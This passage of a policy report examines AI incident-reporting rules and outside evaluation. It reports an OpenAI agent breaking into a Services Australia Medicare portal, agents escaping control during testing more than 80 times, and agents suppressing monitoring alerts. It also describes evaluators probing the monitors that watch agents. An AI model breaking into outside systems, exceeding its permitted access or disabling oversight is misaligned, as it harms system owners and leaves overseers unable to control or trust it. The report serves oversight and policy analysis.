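A shorter reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. The EU's list of incidents is the broadest because it includes serious property damage well below a billion dollars.

### The break-in at Services Australia

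Most incidents will probably be small, so a less dramatic case than the attack on Hugging Face is a better test of these definitions. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Services Australia portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out its instructions, and it read parts of the internal program files and wrote a small test file. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public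 Files*, OpenAI says the episode arose during an internal evaluation.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's contact with three other Australian sites, including the health institute's, as "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the later account of a failed attempt to get non-public data there.

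OpenAI and the Australian government were both slow to pass on news of the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after finding the problem and 83 days after the break-in. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

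Probably none of the three regimes would have required a report. New York's law wasn't yet in force. California's law probably wouldn't have required one because the incident caused no death or injury, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, although it got around the portal's blocks. Under EU rules, the break-in comes closest to the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but a minor intrusion may not be serious enough. The break-in also happened outside the EU, and the Act's exclusion for research models may apply.

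If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, or 27 August under California's. These dates assume that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 12 August, the latest possible date. All three are at least two weeks before the actual email. But the report would have gone to officials in New York, Brussels or California. SB 53 doesn't require a developer whose agent breaks into a system to warn the system's owner, even though the owner is the one who can repair it.

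These deadlines also start only when the developer finds the problem. They would not have applied during the first 54 days, before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and a company with worse monitoring would have gone even longer without having to report. A reporting duty works much better together with a duty to monitor tests and training runs for such behaviour.

### The case for "trust but verify"

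Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to learn what stricter rules should contain. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 therefore relies on the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, had set out this approach before the law passed.

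The argument is persuasive for a field in which tests go out of date within months. However, SB 53 does much more to establish the trust than the verification. It requires companies to make disclosures and punishes false ones, but it doesn't give officials routine power to inspect companies' tests. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They advise California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They expect early decisions about the detail of frameworks and the triage of incident reports to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

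In frameworks, promises that outsiders can check may no longer make sense a year later. If a developer commits to 50 runs on a named cyber range before each release, anyone can check whether it did so, but the commitment becomes useless once models solve that range every time, as happened with AISI's Zero Energy. A promise to report certain facts about every danger test, such as the number of runs, the harness and the budget, would last longer because it leaves the choice of test open.

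If developers had to report every unauthorised action, the Office of Emergency Services could receive far more reports than it could read. Under the current definition, it may receive almost none, which would leave it little evidence for improving the rules. One solution would be to require a brief notice whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, and a full report only when the harm or the method is serious. The Australian break-in would have needed only the brief notice.

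One of the Carnegie writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which may help the report influence how California applies the law. Another now works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It was the first lawsuit by a state over such attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

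The suit relies on older and more general laws than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims:

- Under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents into other people's systems without permission.
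- Under the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people, it alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk.

California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI's account of the alerts in May and June gives the second allegation some support but doesn't settle whether the company broke the law. No court has ruled on either allegation.

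The most widely quoted figure comes from Bonta, who called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent visiting a forbidden website. The total also depends on how thoroughly OpenAI checked its records, and a rival that reviewed fewer records would report fewer cases.

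The parties also disagree about how serious the other incidents were. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it hasn't found another as severe as the Hugging Face incident, and that the state cites the Australian break-in in response. On the public evidence, OpenAI is right that the Australian case was much smaller. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also refers to foreign government databases with sensitive health information. If those databases include the Medicare portal, the complaint conflicts with the Australian government's description of the portal's data as non-sensitive.

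OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, quoted in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and to its stronger safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, and OpenAI has published far more about its own than the law required, but neither fact addresses the claim that its earlier statements about safe testing were misleading.

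OpenAI also denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. The complaint alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relays a CyberScoop report.

The complaint also mentions OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to SB 53's deception clause than the Australian case does, but it meets the definition only if the agents deceived OpenAI and their behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

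The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although the court could also count misleading statements as violations. The other remedies could matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, says a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards. He adds that evidence exchanged before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that.

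### What a reader can check in a published evaluation report

People outside the company and the government have to rely mainly on what developers publish. The California Legislature passed SB 53 in 2025 partly because it found that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. Reporting on agents is worse. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Many of those agents are built on another company's model. That company may have published tests of the model, but not with the product's harness and tools.

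Incidents often become public late. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies have disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia, OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents even when it isn't sure they are significant.

A reader who compares a developer's system card with its safety framework can check whether the developer tested for every danger the framework names, whether it reports a result for each threshold, and whether the wording of a threshold has changed since the last model. If the card gives the number of runs, the reader can also work out how strong the evidence is. Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own findings for comparison, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra.

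Without the tasks and trajectories, readers of a published evaluation result can't tell whether the grader was right, whether the agent cheated, or whether a better harness would have raised the score. The result may also come from an earlier version of the model than the one being sold.

Selective reporting is especially hard to detect. Suppose a model's true success rate at a dangerous task is 30%, and the developer tests it in five separate sets of ten runs. The chance that all ten runs in a given set fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, and the chance that at least one of the five sets turns out this way is 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵, or about 13%. If the developer publishes only that set, readers will apply the usual bound for ten failures in ten runs and wrongly conclude that the success rate is below 26%. Nothing in the report would reveal the other 40 runs. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might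 cover this, but someone would first have to find out about the missing results.

A developer could remove much of this doubt with a short table for each danger test, listing the model version, the harness, the budget, the active safeguards, and the results of every set of runs, including any the developer considers unrepresentative. Almost none of this would help an attacker, so developers could seldom justify redacting it on security grounds.

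## Who does the testing: access, independence and quality of outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can examine the runs, settings and records that a published report leaves out, but most depend on the developer for that access, and some also need its permission to publish. The value of outside testing therefore varies greatly between agreements.

### Tests, audits and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators test a model by running their own tasks on it, as AISI did on its Zero Energy range. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, long autonomous work and the planning of laboratory experiments. Each test's result applies to one version of one model, with a particular harness and budget.

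An audit compares what a company did with a standard, such as its own safety framework. The auditor might check whether the company ran every test it had promised and whether anyone followed up on alerts. A company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model if the standard is weak.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff. The evaluator may use this access to test models, audit the company or both.

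People often confuse testing with auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots, not audits. METR was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which said that to judge GPT-4 reliably, it would need to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training) of the model.

Some outside evaluators only check the developer's assessment. The Frontier Model Forum calls this confirmation and distinguishes it from applying independent methods. Confirmation takes less work, but it can repeat the developer's mistakes. For example, a reviewer who confirms that an agent failed all ten runs may not notice that it would have succeeded with a better harness.

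### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator can find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Faults that ordinary users can trigger | Whether the model lacks a skill or a filter blocked it |
| A pre-release model with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | Dangerous skills, and some signs that the model recognises tests | How training produced the behaviour |
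| Internal documents and answers from staff | Gaps in the developer's argument that a model is safe | Evidence that the company doesn't mention |
| Checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and training data | When a bad habit appeared, and whether training rewarded it | How managers responded |
| Access like an employee's | Ignored alerts, unreported incidents and broken promises | Whatever the agreement excludes |

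METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to exceed OpenAI's danger thresholds. The review was deliberately narrow in scope and produced 17 recommendations. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. Such a review can improve the developer's experiments, but the public learns only what the developer allows the reviewer to publish.

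When METR reviewed Anthropic's first risk report the same year, it read drafts with and without redactions, so it could comment on what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic also gave METR additional unpublished evidence, in writing and in conversation.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies instead of particular releases, so it could cover models that the public might never see. The companies still decided what unpublished information METR could disclose.

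Outside evaluators with access inside a company can also test its defences. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar findings from a three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Someone with access only to the public product could not have found these flaws.

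Time also limits what an evaluator can find. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and were invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

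Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason, after internal approval. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

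Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

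Few of Anthropic's evaluators get these terms. The company is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report at this tier. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the highest tier. Readers therefore need to know the tier to judge a claim that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model.

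Two METR publications of 5 November show how a high-access review can work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

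For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The assessment may have fallen under different terms from the ones announced then.

The second publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing this disagreement shows that METR does more than endorse its host's conclusions, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust because they can't see the evidence behind it.

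Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

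Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcements at length and gives the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
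| Transluce, an AI research lab | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

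Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, Apollo needs training records to check the claim about training, and records of how OpenAI's staff used the models to check the claim about internal use.

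OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for what OpenAI employees tell Apollo's researchers, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alert, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and the records didn't show it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions.

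OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, and follow-up questions about confidential information have to go through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). An engineer who had seen something worrying might never meet the evaluators. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this problem.

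Critics say that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Thezvi notes that the projects are short pilots without access to staff's Slack messages, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. Balesni recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. The published terms support the dismissed researchers' main complaint, though they may have a grievance against the company. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

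Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what assessors examine. That is a fair objection to calling these agreements independent audits. The agreements could still produce useful results, because METR can choose what to look for within the training run and may find problems that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce also plans a second project in early 2027 on how test results inform release decisions, which would come closer to an audit.

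### Laws, bills and the White House Accord

Both companies' arrangements are voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual third-party audits from 2028.

The 2025 versions of two California bills would have set rules for AI assessors. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published a list of them and let people report misconduct.

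The legal defence in SB 813 would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. The register in AB 1405 would make it easier to identify bad auditors after complaints, but enrolment wouldn't prove that an auditor could test an agent well.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the least legal force. NDTV Profit reported that month that the accord is legally unenforceable, and *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI cites its four agreements to support its own commitments under the accord. Both METR's employee-like access and SecureBio's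 review of one chapter would satisfy the pledge as Anthropic describes it, so the pledge guarantees the public very little.

### Who pays, and who can enter the market

An assessor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and a developer that can choose its assessor can look for a favourable one. Suppose five assessors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If a regulator assigned one of them, the model would have a 20% chance of passing. If the developer could try all five and publish only a favourable result, the chance would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A regulator could prevent this by assigning assessors or by requiring developers to disclose every assessor they hire.

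METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's funding comes from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies, including the UK's AISI. But METR's work would be much harder without developers' cooperation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A member of Redwood Research says in the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood's survival. Organisations like Redwood can therefore be blunter, but they may have less access.

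Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have committed at least $1 billion each to develop new safeguards. Accenture is large enough to survive without the deal, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic satisfied. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and considers Goodfire's project closer to contract work than to outside scrutiny.

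The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights advocacy group in Washington, examines the growing number of proposals for outside assessment in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). CDT accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem because evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to.

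CDT also warns about capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they oversee, and about "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). These are rules that established companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. Expensive audits could shut out small developers, and strict licensing could shut out small assessors, so only a few large firms would remain on each side. CDT adds that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. For example, an assessor licensed to look for biological weapons might never check whether a hiring agent discriminates.

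Supporters of private auditing reply that governments lack the staff and technical expertise to do all the work, and may adapt too slowly as models change. They also argue that good audits would give customers and investors more confidence in AI. A private market could grow faster than a government agency even if developers didn't choose their own auditors. A regulator could charge developers fees and use the money to pay assessors it selects, which would keep private expertise while weakening the financial tie between developers and assessors.

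Miranda Bogen, who leads CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. There are few documented cases of companies responding to adverse findings, which supports her argument.

### The quality of outside evaluators

Independent evaluators can still do poor work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the assurance of AI systems, which includes testing and auditing, as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. Clients can check whether an accounting auditor holds a recognised qualification, but no equivalent is well established for people who test AI agents. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, to which METR staff contributed. Such a standard helps readers compare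 evaluation agreements, but it doesn't measure whether an evaluator can build a sound task or grader.

Evaluators' methods can also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An evaluator who has long done that kind of testing may know little about harnesses or containment.

Poor containment can harm other people. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in evaluations run by two outside testing partners. ITPro has linked the testing company Irregular to misconfigurations behind incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If several developers rely on the same tester, one faulty set-up can affect all of them.

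Deep access also makes the evaluator a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets needs strong security, and the cost is another obstacle for small organisations.

### Government testers in Washington and London

Government testers don't need fees from developers, but they need a budget and some protection from political pressure. The US centre, CAISI, has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, although that money may have to last several years.

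The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. The evidence comes from anonymous sources and doesn't show that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders can't check this unless the centre publishes its results.

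The UK's AISI is in much better condition. It published the limitations of Zero Energy with the results, and described in detail its own agents' misconduct on the live internet. Its openness about that failure makes its other findings more credible. However, AISI has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, so it also depends on cooperation. It is part of a government too, so future ministers could cut its budget or discourage unwelcome reports.

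Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked in the same Associated Press article what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that governments know about real attackers. Another is that they can repeat some of the private evaluators' tests, which would expose assessors that are too lenient or not good enough.

### Contracts that forbid customers to test

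Customers are well placed to evaluate an agent because they know the work it will do and the systems it will access, but some vendors try to prevent this by contract. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that was about to license a new AI product when it found a clause banning any "test or review" of the system. Read literally, the clause could have stopped the school's own experts from checking how often the product made mistakes.

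US federal agencies have more protection because White House procurement rules from 2025 require them to ensure that contracts don't prevent the testing and monitoring they must carry out. Ho and colleagues conclude that a ban like the one in the law school's contract would conflict with these rules if an agency bought a system that affected people's rights.

Private buyers have to negotiate for themselves. The law school got the restriction removed at the last minute. Ho and colleagues suggest that the clause may have been standard wording in the seller's contract. If so, other customers may have accepted it without noticing, and some could probably get it removed by asking.
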